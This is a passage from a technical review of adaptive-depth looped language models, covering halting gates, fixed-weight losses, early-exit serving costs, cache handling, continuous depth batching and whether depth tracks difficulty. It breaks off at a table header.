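Looping seems to help models combine facts rather than store them. Zhu and colleagues found that small test models could store about two bits of knowledge per parameter with or without loops. They also trained models on modular arithmetic, where every result is the remainder after division by 23. On expressions with 24 operations, a three-layer model got 11.0% right when it ran its layers once and 92.2% when it ran them four times. A model with twelve distinct layers, which uses as much computation as the looped one, got 34.8%.

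Ouro's exit gate works like PonderNet's halting unit. Its outputs give a probability pₜ of stopping at each of the four loops. In the first stage, the gate and the language model train together on

loss = Σ pₜ × Lₜ − β × H(p),

where Lₜ is the prediction loss after loop *t* and H(p) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities. The entropy term pulls the gate towards giving all four loops the same probability. PonderNet's geometric prior would instead favour early stops. Without some such term, the gate tends to end up always choosing the last loop. Later loops usually predict better, so the gate gives them more probability, which gives them more training, which improves them further.

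In the second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the gate. For each token, they measure how much the latest loop reduced the loss, and turn this into a target probability w of continuing:

I = max(0, Lₜ₋₁ − Lₜ), and w = σ(50 × (I − 0.005)).

If a loop reduces the loss by 0.1, w is 0.99. If it reduces the loss by 0.005, w is 0.5. I is never negative, so w never falls below σ(−0.25), or about 0.44, even when a loop makes the prediction worse. The formula therefore cannot produce the targets near zero that Zhu and colleagues describe as recommending an exit, and the gate gets strong signals to continue but only weak ones to stop. Each target also depends on the improvement from a single loop, so it discourages running a useless loop to reach a useful one.

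At run time, the model stops once the cumulative stopping probability passes a threshold that the operator sets. Balagansky and Gavrilov used the same rule in PALBERT.

On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the fully trained gate reached 66% at an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 64% for the gate after the first stage alone. A much simpler rule stops when the hidden state has changed little since the last loop. At an average of two to three loops, it came within one or two points of the fully trained gate, which makes it about as good as the first-stage gate.

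Zhu and colleagues also tested Ouro with the number of loops fixed at each value from one to eight. The table shows results on MMLU for the smaller base model and on olympiad problems for the larger model, which had been trained further on written reasoning.

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 41.2% | 60.4% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 66.6% | 65.8% | 65.3% | 64.5% |
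| Olympiad problems | 19.0% | 68.6% | 75.6% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.2% | 57.6% | 39.3% |

One loop is far too few, and running more than the four loops used in training makes results worse, especially on the olympiad problems. The model can therefore save computation only by stopping after two or three loops instead of four.

### Whether Ouro's gate tells tokens apart

Mishra and colleagues found that Ouro's gate uses little of even this range. At some thresholds most tokens exit after loop 2, and at others most exit after loop 3. Practically none exit after loop 1. Most tokens also exit at the same depth as the previous token. In the versions trained on written reasoning, nearly all prompt tokens and about 80% of generated tokens exited after loop 2 when the threshold was 0.3.

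They blame the entropy term, which applies to every token separately. Suppose there are two loops, one token needs only the first and another needs both. The ideal gate gives them stopping probabilities of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each of these is far from an even split, with a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the loss penalizes the gate for being sure. The average over both tokens, however, is (0.5, 0.5), which is exactly even. Mishra and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to the average of the stopping probabilities over a training batch:

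loss = average over tokens of (Σ pₜ × Lₜ) + β × KL(p̄ ‖ prior),

where p̄ is that average. The gate can then be certain about each token as long as the exits are spread out overall.

Mishra and colleagues tested this on looped models with 160 million parameters. With the original penalty, most tokens exited after loop 3 or 4, and neighbouring tokens exited together. With the new penalty, a sizeable share of tokens exited after one or two loops, and neighbouring tokens often differed by two or more loops. In the few samples they inspected, the early exits were easy tokens such as commas and spaces. But when they applied the new penalty at full strength from the start of training, the model did all its work in the first loop and left its state unchanged in the rest. Nobody has yet shown that the fix works in a model of Ouro's size.

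### A gate that alters what it selects from

In Ouro's first stage, as in PonderNet, the gate's probabilities determine where the model stops and also weight the loss at each loop, which affects how useful each hidden state becomes. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) tested whether combining these two roles does damage.

The gate affects the predictions it selects from, because its probabilities also weight each loop's error in the loss. If the gate gives loop 2 a probability of 0.05 on a hard input, the error at loop 2 gets a weight of only 5%, so training does little to correct it. The prediction there stays poor, which tends to keep the gate's probability for that loop low.

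Popescu and colleagues compared this with a loss whose weights are the same for every input:

loss = Σ πₜ × Lₜ.

One version weights all six loops equally. Another uses the geometric weights 0.3, 0.21, 0.147, 0.103, 0.072 and 0.168, where the last loop gets the remainder. These models have no gate, so after training a simple rule determines when to stop looping. Most of the comparisons use the margin, which here means the gap between the two highest raw scores.

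The main test was modular arithmetic again, with expressions of up to ten operations. The models applied a block of four layers up to six times. The table gives the lowest average number of loops at which each model reached a given accuracy on new expressions, as a mean over three training runs. A dash means no run reached that accuracy.

| Loss weights | Stopping rule | 95% accuracy | 98% | 99% |
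|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, equal | Same loop for every input | 4.50 | 6.00 | – |
| Fixed, equal | Margin | 2.19 | 2.66 | – |
| From a linear gate, equal prior | The gate | 4.49 | 4.49 | – |
| From a larger gate, equal prior | The gate | 4.30 | – | – |
| Fixed, geometric | Same loop for every input | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Fixed, geometric | Margin | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| From a linear gate, geometric prior | The gate | 2.80 | – | – |
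| From a larger gate, geometric prior | The gate | 3.58 | – | – |

With geometric weights, the margin rule reached 95% accuracy at 1.38 loops, compared with 2.80 for the linear gate and 3.58 for a larger, two-layer gate. The comparison favoured the gates, because each used the best of several settings for β. When every input stopped at the same loop, the model with fixed geometric weights reached 95% at an average of 2.50 loops across the three runs. This was fewer than either gate needed, so a better stopping rule cannot fully explain the difference.

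When Popescu and colleagues forced an exit after every loop and read out the answer, the models with fixed weights were often right early, even on long expressions. The models trained with gates were often less accurate at the early loops. Their gates sent longer expressions to later loops, but the predictions there were not always accurate enough to justify the extra loops.

Two explanations remained. The gates might be too simple to detect a good stopping point, or joint training might have produced a trajectory with few good stopping points. To separate these explanations, Popescu and colleagues froze trained models and fitted new gates to their hidden states. The new gates could therefore change which loop the model stopped at, but not the prediction at any loop.

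On the frozen fixed-weight models, the new gates nearly matched the accuracy of the last loop at a much lower average depth. On the frozen models from joint training, they did no better than the original gates. Since the same types of gate worked on the fixed-weight models, this failure comes mainly from the trajectories that joint training produced. New gates trained with PonderNet's loss did better than those trained on a target like that of Ouro's second stage. The latter tended to stop later, as would be expected if their target had Ouro's floor of 0.44.

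Fixed weights also need tuning. When Popescu and colleagues put half or more of the weight on the first loop, the later loops got worse and the model's best accuracy fell. The advantage also depends on the task. On parity, every method scored about 99%, and the fixed version with equal weights averaged 1.30 loops, compared with 1.77 for the linear gate and 2.37 for the larger gate.

### The same comparison on Ouro

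Popescu and colleagues then compared Ouro's own gate with simple stopping rules on six multiple-choice benchmarks and both model sizes. For each of the 12 combinations, they used validation data to choose the best simple rule and its threshold. The simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five cases, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three.

The gate did better equally often. It was more accurate with fewer loops in two cases, and matched the simple rule's accuracy with fewer loops in a third. In the other six, the more accurate method used more loops. Averaged over all 12 cases, the results were nearly the same: the gate scored 69.2% with 3.27 loops, and the simple rules scored 68.9% with 3.21. The comparison favored the simple rules, because it set the best of several against a single gate. No single rule was best in every case, so an operator would have to choose one for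 each task.

This result is weaker than the one on arithmetic and comes from a narrower test. Both kinds of rule were applied to the same trajectory, which Ouro's training had already determined, so the comparison cannot show whether fixed loss weights would have produced a better model. Mishra and colleagues' findings suggest one reason Ouro's gate may have done little damage. If the entropy term keeps the stopping probabilities similar for all tokens, the loss weights are nearly fixed anyway.

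Popescu and colleagues also tested whether fewer loops save time on a consumer graphics card. The first table covers arithmetic models with geometric weights or a geometric prior.

| Arithmetic model | Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average loops | Milliseconds per example | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Last loop | 100.0% | 6.00 | 0.066 | 1.00× |
| Fixed weights | Top probability | 100.0% | 1.26 | 0.049 | 1.36× |
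| Fixed weights | Margin | 100.0% | 1.26 | 0.051 | 1.29× |
| Fixed weights | Change in the prediction | 99.9% | 2.32 | 0.060 | 1.11× |
| Fixed weights | Movement of the hidden state | 99.5% | 5.80 | 0.074 | 0.90× |
| Linear gate | Last loop | 76.1% | 6.00 | 0.066 | 1.00× |
| Linear gate | The gate | 75.4% | 1.59 | 0.053 | 1.24× |

Cutting the loops by 79% reduced the time by only about a quarter, because the looped block is so small that other operations take much of the time. The rule based on how much the hidden state moves stopped so late that checking it took more time than it saved. The gate model in this table is a weak example because it scored only 76% even with all six loops, while the best gate settings reached 95%.

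The second table covers the smaller Ouro model.

| Benchmark | Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average loops | Milliseconds per example | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | Last loop | 43.0% | 4.00 | 99.1 | 1.00× |
| | The gate | 42.0% | 2.80 | 69.3 | 1.43× |
| | Angle between hidden states | 39.4% | 2.01 | 49.8 | 1.99× |
| ARC-Easy | Last loop | 84.0% | 4.00 | 170.9 | 1.00× |
| | The gate | 82.4% | 2.53 | 108.0 | 1.58× |
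| | Margin | 82.8% | 2.98 | 127.3 | 1.34× |
| ARC-Challenge | Last loop | 60.2% | 4.00 | 616.2 | 1.00× |
| | The gate | 59.5% | 2.65 | 408.8 | 1.51× |
| | Movement of the hidden state | 59.7% | 2.86 | 440.3 | 1.40× |
| CommonsenseQA | Last loop | 75.6% | 4.00 | 79.9 | 1.00× |
| | The gate | 75.1% | 3.23 | 64.4 | 1.24× |
| | Margin | 75.4% | 3.31 | 66.1 | 1.21× |

Here the time falls in proportion to the number of loops. Popescu and colleagues describe these figures as estimates. In multiple-choice tests, the model only has to score the given answers. Writing a long text is harder to speed up, because later tokens may need results from loops that earlier tokens skipped.

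### Learning to stop by reinforcement learning

*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* also treats stopping as part of training, but its method, RL-Halting, is meant to make looped models reliable on inputs longer than those in training, not to save computation. A halting unit gives a stopping probability at each loop, as in PonderNet. Training then samples one stopping point, scores only the prediction there, and uses REINFORCE to make stopping points with a low loss more likely. An entropy bonus keeps the choice from becoming deterministic.

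The experiments trained a three-layer block on inputs with fewer than 20 symbols and tested it on inputs of 20 to 60 symbols. An answer counted as correct only if every symbol was right. The table gives accuracy on the longer inputs for four ways of choosing the number of loops during training.

| Task | Always 20 | One per symbol | One per symbol, varied by up to 5 | RL-Halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
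| Binary addition | 17.8% | 14.3% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Nested structure (Dyck-1) | 51.8% | 34.2% | 85.4% | 93.2% |
| Listing the distinct symbols | 24.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 77.5% |
| Copying the input | 33.0% | 43.8% | 54.4% | 41.3% |

RL-Halting did best on three of the four tasks. The exception was copying, where repeated training runs gave very similar results, so the method was consistently learning a computation that did not extend well to longer inputs.

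PonderNet-style training was unstable on binary addition. Its oracle accuracy, measured at the best loop for each input, averaged 29.4%, with a standard deviation of 15.1 points between runs. RL-Halting averaged 45.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The PonderNet version often put nearly all its stopping probability on a single loop. The suggested cause is the feedback that Zhu and colleagues also describe, in which a loop that happens to get more probability early on also gets more training. Without the entropy bonus, RL-Halting also settled on nearly one loop, and its oracle accuracy fell to 12.5%. With a bonus a hundred times the usual size, its oracle accuracy was 31.4%.

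These results complicate the lesson from the Cambridge study by Popescu and colleagues. RL-Halting's halting unit also decides which loops are trained, since the model learns only at the sampled loop. For the same stopping probabilities, each loop's prediction loss gets the same average weight as in PonderNet. Unlike in PonderNet, the halting unit's own gradient never reaches the looped block. A gate that affects the loss weights can therefore work, but it needs something to stop it from settling too early.

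Another experiment in the same work supports fixed weights more directly. It averaged the loss over all loops within five of the input's length, with no random draws. On binary addition, this reduced the standard deviation between runs to 3.9 points, from 9.9 when training used a single fixed loop for each length. Drawing loops at random from the same range gave a standard deviation of 5.9 points, but accuracy was about three points higher.

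### Small looped models for puzzles

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) also learns to halt by reinforcement learning, though it is not a language model. It takes in a whole puzzle grid, such as a Sudoku, and outputs a completed one. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes its two small transformer modules, one low-level and one high-level, which each update their own hidden state. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that HRM solved hard Sudokus and mazes with only 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples.

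After a set number of updates, which make up one segment, a halting unit estimates the value of stopping and the value of running another segment. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) gives the formula as

(Q_halt, Q_continue) = σ(θ·z),

where z is the high-level module's state and θ holds trained parameters. The unit learns by Q-learning, which estimates the reward that each action eventually leads to. The value of continuing depends on what happens next, so training has to run a further pass just to calculate the target.

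*Less is More* (2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which removes that extra pass. TRM also replaces HRM's two modules with a single network that has half as many layers, and generalizes better.

Models in this family can reach high accuracy without halting early at test time. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) switched halting off in its main tests and ran every puzzle for the full number of segments. Its own model solved 98.4% of a set of very hard Sudokus. With two attempts per task, it solved 59.5% of ARC-AGI-1 and 11.7% of ARC-AGI-2, puzzle sets that require inferring a rule from a few example grids.

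Halting matters more for training time. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) trained a related model on ARC-AGI in five days with eight GPUs, and estimated that a looped transformer without halting would need about 97 days. The lack of halting is one of two inefficiencies behind the 97-day estimate, so it accounts for only part of the difference.

The halting unit can also help choose between answers. TRM alone solves 87.4% of the very hard Sudokus. According to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), Dillon ran several networks on each puzzle and kept the answer from whichever halted first, which raised the score to 97%. Training one network with four parallel hidden states gave 96.9% using the compute of a single model. Another variant, Probabilistic TRM, adds noise to parallel runs and uses the halting unit to pick one. It solved 98.75%.

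## Why fewer steps do not always save time

A model that runs 40% fewer loops per token does not necessarily take 40% less time to generate text. In Popescu and colleagues' multiple-choice tests of Ouro, time fell along with the number of loops, but when a server generates text for many users at once, much of the time saving can disappear.

### A batch waits for its slowest token

Servers process requests in batches because much of the time needed to generate a token is spent reading the model's weights from memory, and one read can serve the whole batch. In *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX*, Liu, Alexander and colleagues (2025) give the example of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, where one generation step took 25.4 milliseconds with 16 requests and 28.1 with 47. Nearly three times as many tokens took only about 10% longer.

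Suppose a batch contains 8 tokens, one from each of eight texts. Each token independently stops after 2 loops with probability 0.8 and after 4 otherwise, so the mean is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 loops. But the batch finishes after 2 loops only if all eight tokens stop there, and the probability of that is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The batch therefore runs 0.17 × 2 + 0.83 × 4 = 3.66 loops on average. Compared with always running 4 loops, the average token needs 40% fewer, but the batch runs only 8% fewer. With 32 tokens, the chance that all of them stop early is below one in a thousand, so the batch saves practically no time.

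Wu and colleagues measured this effect in trained models. In a looped model with 370 million parameters and a limit of eight loops, tokens stopped after an average of 2.8 loops, but batches of 32 ran for an average of 4.4. Generation was about 1.6 times as fast as with all eight loops, whereas a fixed depth of 2.8 loops would have made it about 2.3 times as fast. In the larger Ouro model, at a threshold that preserves prediction quality, tokens skip about 10% of the loops, but a batch of 32 skips about 1%.

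Deciding early exits by a vote across the batch does not solve the problem. Liu, Alexander and colleagues tested this on a 13-billion-parameter LayerSkip model with 64 simultaneous requests. When each request ran alone, about half the tokens exited early and the model scored 43.0% on a set of hard reasoning problems. Under a majority vote, 28% of tokens were forced to exit even though the model's confidence in them was too low, and accuracy fell to 13.2%. Requiring a unanimous vote protected accuracy, but almost no tokens exited early.

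Removing stopped tokens from the batch saves little when reading the weights takes most of the time. When Wu and colleagues removed them before each loop, generation was about 15% slower than when they let them wait. DREX, a system by Liu, Alexander and colleagues, instead holds back the tokens that need the deeper layers until several steps' worth have accumulated, then runs those layers once for all of them. In a test with artificial exits, where 90% of tokens left after a quarter of the layers, this made the 70-billion-parameter model about 2.2 times as fast. Removing stopped tokens at every step gained at most 7%. Holding tokens back makes output uneven, with the longest pauses between tokens up to 2.6 times as long.

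### Entries that a stopped token never computed

Attention compares the current token with a "key" vector from each earlier token, and uses the results to weight the earlier tokens' "value" vectors. The model stores these vectors in a key–value cache to avoid recomputing them. Each layer has its own entries, and a looped model normally has separate entries for each loop.

Suppose one word stops after loop 2 and the next word needs 4 loops. In loop 3, the next word's attention needs the first word's loop-3 key and value, which the model never computed. It could have computed them if the first word had stayed in a waiting batch, but then stopping would have saved no work.

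Leaving the entries out makes predictions worse. Wu and colleagues compared their adaptive 370-million-parameter model with one that ran the same number of loops for every token. The adaptive model's prediction loss was 0.035 bits per byte of text higher than the fixed model's when the missing entries were left out, but 0.020 lower when they were filled in from the loop where each token stopped.

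One way to supply the missing keys and values is to copy the token's last hidden state forward and compute them from it, as the Depth-Adaptive Transformer and CALM do. This takes one matrix multiplication per skipped layer, according to *An Efficient Inference Framework for Early-exit Large Language Models* (2024). The copied state is only an approximation, though, and *Position-Aware Depth Decay Decoding* (2025) warns that its errors can spread to later tokens. In looped models, Wu and colleagues found that copying was worse than leaving the entries out in two of their three model sizes, and that it ruined the smaller Ouro model's predictions. The layers had never received a frozen state like this as input during training.

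A simpler remedy in looped models is to reuse the deepest stored entry. Since every loop has the same weights, a layer's loop-2 entry can stand in for its missing loop-3 entry without any calculation. Geiping and colleagues did this with Huginn, and Wu and colleagues filled their entries the same way. Mishra and colleagues point each deeper loop to the best available entry, and report further gains from training the model with the same kind of cache.

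A more drastic version keeps only one entry per layer for each token, and each loop overwrites it. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, by Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, tested this on school maths without early exits, using 4 loops for Ouro and 16 for Huginn.

| Entries kept in each looped layer | Ouro accuracy | Ouro memory per token | Huginn accuracy | Huginn memory per token |
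|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each loop | 78.1% | 768 KiB | 30.9% | 1,402 KiB |
| One for the first loop, one shared by the rest | 72.4% | 384 KiB | 32.8% | 248 KiB |
| One shared by all loops | 0.2% | 192 KiB | 32.5% | 165 KiB |

Unlike Ouro, Huginn tolerates sharing memory entries. Zhu and colleagues had reported 78.9% for Ouro with a single shared entry, possibly because they kept separate entries for the prompt. Memory use limits how many requests fit in a batch. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?*, found that one server program reserved 256 layer entries per Huginn token and never used 124 of them. On a consumer graphics card, only two of their test requests fitted into memory at once. Removing the unused entries made room for 1.88 times as many tokens.

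The missing entries can also be computed later. *EE-LLM* (2023) keeps a list of recent tokens with missing entries and adds them to the next full pass, which processes them in parallel with the new token. The results are exact, but *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers* (2024) notes that this shortens the wait without reducing the total computation. The method therefore depends on spare capacity, which a busy server may not have. If every token stops at the same loop, there is no reason to compute the deeper entries. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that Ouro's predictions would be the same without them, because no token ever reads them.

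*SkipDecode* (2023) uses a fixed schedule to avoid both missing cache entries and texts in a batch waiting for each other. All texts in a batch exit at the same depth at a given position, and no position exits later than the one before it. The schedule cannot give extra layers to a hard token late in a text, but it is fast. In *River-LLM*, Shen and Zou (2026) compared remedies on a small Llama model at similar accuracy. The fixed schedule took less time per token than copying states forward, while leaving entries out required the model to run more layers to make up for the lost accuracy. Their own method sends stopped tokens through compressed copies of the remaining layers, which run 2.4 times as fast as the originals and produce all the entries. It sped up generation by a factor of 1.53 to 2.16.

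### The cost of deciding

Graphics processors (GPUs) work best with a fixed sequence of operations. A server can record the operations for a generation step once and replay them with little work by the main processor, but only if the sizes and memory locations of the data stay the same. A gate that sends some tokens through a layer and others past it breaks this pattern.

Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki (2026), in *vSkipper*, measured the speed of FlexiDepth, a version of Llama 3 8B with gates that skip 8 of its 32 layers on average. In a standard generation program, FlexiDepth was 21% slower than the original model with one request, because the gates' overhead outweighed the time saved by skipping layers. It was about 15% slower with eight requests, where a layer still had to run whenever any token needed it.

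One system groups tokens within a fixed recording of GPU operations and switches the gates on only when they are expected to save more time than they add. On an A100 GPU, the gates add 2.67 milliseconds per generation step. A skipped layer still computes the current token's keys and values, so during generation the gates save time mainly by avoiding reads of earlier tokens' entries in the cache. If half the decisions at 16 gated layers are to skip, and each layer holds 4 KB per token, the gates avoid reading 0.5 × 16 × 4 = 32 KB for every token in the cache. The GPU can read about 5 GB in 2.67 milliseconds, so the gates save time only if the cache holds more than about 158,000 tokens. With the server close to capacity, the system cut average response times by 37% on school maths and 14% on a set of reasoning problems.

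Other parts of the running time do not shrink with depth. In Wu and colleagues' models, running one loop was only about three times as fast as running eight, because the layers outside the loop and the output head run either way. Checking whether to stop added 3% to 8% to the running time when processing one text and almost nothing when processing 32. Small overheads also add up within each loop. Lu and colleagues counted 5,689 GPU operations for a single Ouro token, most of them tiny. Merging these made generation 1.11 to 1.59 times as fast without skipping loops or changing any of the 1,014 test outputs. Early exits have sped up the same model by about as much.

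### Continuous depth batching

Looped models can avoid waiting for the slowest token in a way that ordinary models cannot. Every loop uses the same weights, so tokens at loop 1 and loop 4 can go through the block in the same pass, and a new token can immediately replace one that has stopped. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) describes this technique, called continuous depth batching. Early estimates of its speed came from simulations or left out overhead such as scheduling and reading the prompt. Schwethelm and colleagues built the first complete version in August 2026.

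Their scheduler sorts the work into queues. It first sends any tokens that have left the loop through the final layers and the output head. Each produces the next token of its text, which joins the queue for the loop. The scheduler then takes new prompts if there is room, and otherwise runs the loop again. The table shows the first five passes through Ouro's block in one run with 64 places.

| Pass | Tokens at loop 1 | At loop 2 | At loop 3 | At loop 4 | Tokens that then leave |
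|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 63 | 0 | 29 |
| 4 | 29 | 1 | 0 | 34 | 35 |
| 5 | 35 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

After the second pass, one token leaves and the next token takes its place, starting at loop 1 while the other 63 are at loop 3. By the fourth pass, the batch is still full and contains tokens at three different loops.

Without refilling, the batch would shrink from 64 to 63 and then 34 tokens before starting again, which would save computation but little time. For short texts, reading the weights of Ouro's block takes about 5.4 milliseconds per pass, and each token adds roughly 0.04 milliseconds. A pass takes about 7.9 milliseconds with 64 tokens and 6.6 with 32, so halving the batch saves only 16%. With large batches or long texts, the work for each token takes up a larger share of the time, and refilling matters less.

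The main processor has to assemble each batch before the GPU can run it. If a gate decides after loop 2 whether a token enters loop 3, the GPU sits idle while the processor reads the decision and prepares the batch. Schwethelm and colleagues therefore use a lookahead gate, which decides after loop *r* whether a token enters loop *r* + 2. The processor can then prepare that batch while loop *r* + 1 is running, which reduces the GPU's idle time to almost nothing. They kept the language model frozen and trained the gate to predict the original gate's decisions one loop early, and accuracy stayed about the same. With this gate, a token can exit after loop 2 at the earliest, but Ouro's predictions after one loop are poor anyway. Huginn stops when its hidden state has nearly settled, and it needed only a new threshold to decide one loop earlier.

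On three sets of requests, Ouro with early exits generated 1.32 to 1.53 times as many tokens per second as when it ran four loops for every token, which was 96% to 99% of the estimated maximum for those exits. Huginn reached 1.30 to 1.37 times its full-depth speed, or 83% to 96% of its estimated maximum. Huginn was fastest without refilling, because half its layers are outside the loop and refilling often runs those layers for only a few tokens.

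The maximum speedup depends partly on the prompts, which the model reads at full depth. If generated tokens average 2.5 of 4 loops, generation alone is 1.6 times as fast. When reading prompts takes 36% of the time, the highest share in these tests, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.36 + 0.64/1.6), or about 1.32. At the lowest share, 3.7%, it is about 1.57.

Accuracy on school maths held up well down to an average of about 2.5 loops for Ouro and 8 of 16 for Huginn, though Mishra and colleagues report less favourable results for Ouro at a similar depth. The speed tests did not measure accuracy, because they replayed exits recorded in advance and fixed the length of each answer. They also used a single shared cache entry for both models, a setup in which Ouro solved almost no maths problems. The released Ouro would need a cache four times as large and some copying of entries, so its speedup in practice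 could be smaller.

### Deciding before the loops start

If a scheduler knew each token's depth before the first loop, it could plan every batch in advance and let tokens exit after a single loop. SkipDecode's schedule sets each token's depth in advance, without regard to the content of the text. Mixture-of-Depths uses fixed budgets, which make the total workload predictable but not the depth of each token.

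Predicting the right depth for each token in advance is harder. Schwethelm and colleagues trained a pre-loop gate, which has no results from the loop to use, on the frozen Ouro model. It performed poorly, while the lookahead gate, which lacks only the latest result, matched the original. Bae and colleagues also found that a router that set depths at the start did worse than one that decided at each pass.

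Schwethelm and colleagues suggest combining the two by predicting before the loop whether a token should leave after its first pass, and using lookahead decisions after that. They have not tested this, and it would help only a model that makes good predictions after one pass.

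## Whether computation follows difficulty

Adaptive depth is useful only if the extra steps go to the inputs that need them. People often merge three claims about this that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Depth rises with difficulty | Step counts on inputs of known difficulty |
| Extra steps cause correct answers | The same network's answers to the same input with fewer and more steps |
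| The network can solve harder inputs than it trained on | Accuracy on inputs outside the training range |

A network can take more steps on harder questions without the extra steps improving its answers. If it takes one step per word and harder questions are longer, its depth rises with difficulty even if every answer was already right after the first step. Extra steps can also help even when accuracy is lower on the questions that get them. Suppose a network takes 2 steps on easy questions and gets 95% right, and takes 8 steps on hard ones and gets 60% right. If it would have got only 20% of the hard questions right after 2 steps, the other six steps raised its accuracy on them by 40 percentage points.

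### Why ordinary text cannot settle the matter

Nobody knows how difficult each token in ordinary text is. A low predicted probability is a poor measure of difficulty, because some tokens, such as the ID numbers in Graves's Wikipedia test, stay unpredictable however long the model computes. The improvement from extra loops is a better guide, but it depends on the particular model, so it doesn't establish how much computation the token itself requires.

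The difficulty of whole questions is also hard to measure. *CODA* (2026), which concerns the length of written reasoning, notes that difficulty is not directly observable and that earlier work often relies on human judgement or dataset-specific rules of thumb. Huginn took more loops on moral scenarios than on high-school maths, but there is no independent scale to show whether the moral scenarios were harder.

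Ordinary text may also give a halting unit little to learn from. Wu and colleagues trained looped models with 140 million parameters to run either three or eight loops on every token. The three-loop model was about 0.02 bits per byte worse, compared with a gap of 0.24 between their smallest and largest models. A few tokens may gain much more than this average suggests, but without a measure of difficulty it is hard to say which tokens should benefit most.

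Synthetic tasks avoid the problem because researchers generate the inputs and can set how many operations each answer takes.

### ANIRA: two deciders in the same model

Moosa and colleagues designed ANIRA (Adaptive Neural Iterative Reasoning Architectures), a looped model, to compare depth with known difficulty. It has the same layout as Huginn, with a block that runs up to D times. They compared an early version, which sets the depth before the loop, with an online version, which determines when to stop during the loop. The early version uses each token's hidden state before the loop to assign a probability to every depth from 1 to D, and at test time it uses the most probable depth. The online version has a halting unit like PonderNet's, and at test time it stops once the cumulative stopping probability reaches one half.

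Both versions train on

loss = prediction loss on the answer + γ × KL(q ‖ p), with p(d) proportional to b^(−d),

where q is the token's distribution over depths. The prior p makes each extra loop b times less likely than the one before. Written out, the penalty is

KL(q ‖ p) = ln b × (expected depth) − H(q) + a constant,

where H is the entropy, as in Ouro's loss. With b at 2, each extra expected loop adds about 0.69 to the penalty, before multiplication by γ, which was 0.1 or 0.01. The loss contains no information about how difficult an input is.

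The arithmetic task was the one Popescu and colleagues used, with expressions of 3 to 16 operations and up to 14 loops. In the graph task, the model had to list everything that a node depends on, in a valid order, for graphs of 3 to 30 nodes. In the third task, a single model learned 23 standard algorithmic problems, such as sorting and finding shortest paths. In the fourth, the model had to find the node one to four places further along a cycle. The last three tasks allowed up to six loops.

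Average depth rose with difficulty on all four tasks. During training on arithmetic and graphs, depth first rose, often to near the maximum, as the models learned easy instances and then harder ones. It then fell while accuracy held steady. The models seem to have learned the task at nearly full depth and then stopped using loops they didn't need.

The last synthetic task was an artificial language, which has no single difficulty setting, so Moosa and colleagues ran a parser over the text that the models generated and counted the operations it needed at each token. The rank correlation between expected depth and the number of multiplications the parser used was 0.65 for the early version and 0.49 for the online version, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

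However, a model's expected depth can differ from the depth it actually runs. Wu and colleagues trained one model on a blend of the states from all loops. Its halting unit's probabilities implied an average of 3.7 loops, but tokens ran 7.8 of the 8 available. Their rule stopped a token only when its cumulative stopping probability reached 90%. ANIRA's online version stops at 50%, so the gap between its expected and actual depth is probably smaller.

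### What each decider responded to

The two deciders distributed their loops differently in the graph task. The correct output follows a depth-first search, which goes down one chain of dependencies as far as possible before backing up to try another. Moosa and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the expected depth of each answer token, controlling for graph size.

| Feature at the current token | Early version | Online version |
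|---|---|---|
| Number of nodes that depend on this one | +0.134 | +0.168 |
| Depth reached in the search | −0.005 | +0.302 |
| Number of nodes waiting in the search | +0.047 | +0.171 |
| Nodes whose dependencies are now complete | −0.079 | −0.286 |

Three more levels of search depth are associated with about 0.9 more loops in the online version and almost no change in the early one. The features have different units, so the coefficients are best compared across a row rather than down a column.

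Depth in the early version depended mainly on graph size. When the regression included a linear term for size, each extra node added 0.059 loops, or about 1.6 loops between the smallest and largest graphs. Without that term, the regression explained 28 percentage points less of the variation in depth. In the online version, each node added 0.032 loops, and removing the term reduced the explained variation by only 5 points, about as much as removing search depth.

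The early version's loop counts therefore followed the surface structure of the problem, while the online version's also followed the progress of the algorithm. This is consistent with the early version's decision being made at each token before the loop has done any searching. The regression covers only correctly solved graphs and shows associations, so it does not establish that the loops at any particular token were necessary.

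Surface structure can still be a good guide to where computation is needed. The arithmetic task puts operators before their operands, so (3 + 4) × (2 + 5) becomes × + 3 4 + 2 5. By the time the model reads the second plus sign, it has everything it needs to work out 3 + 4. Moosa and colleagues fitted a formula to the early version, and it explains about 63% of the variation in depth. The formula gives about 1.4 loops at the first plus sign and 5.0 at the second, so the model appears to start calculating while it is still reading the question.

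### Flat depth on school maths

Moosa and colleagues also added both deciders to a looped Llama model and trained it on about 5 billion tokens of mathematical text. They tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths questions generated from templates, with two harder versions that add one or two clauses to each question.

| Questions | Accuracy, 8 loops for every token | Accuracy, early | Average loops, early | Accuracy, online | Average loops, online |
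|---|---|---|---|---|---|
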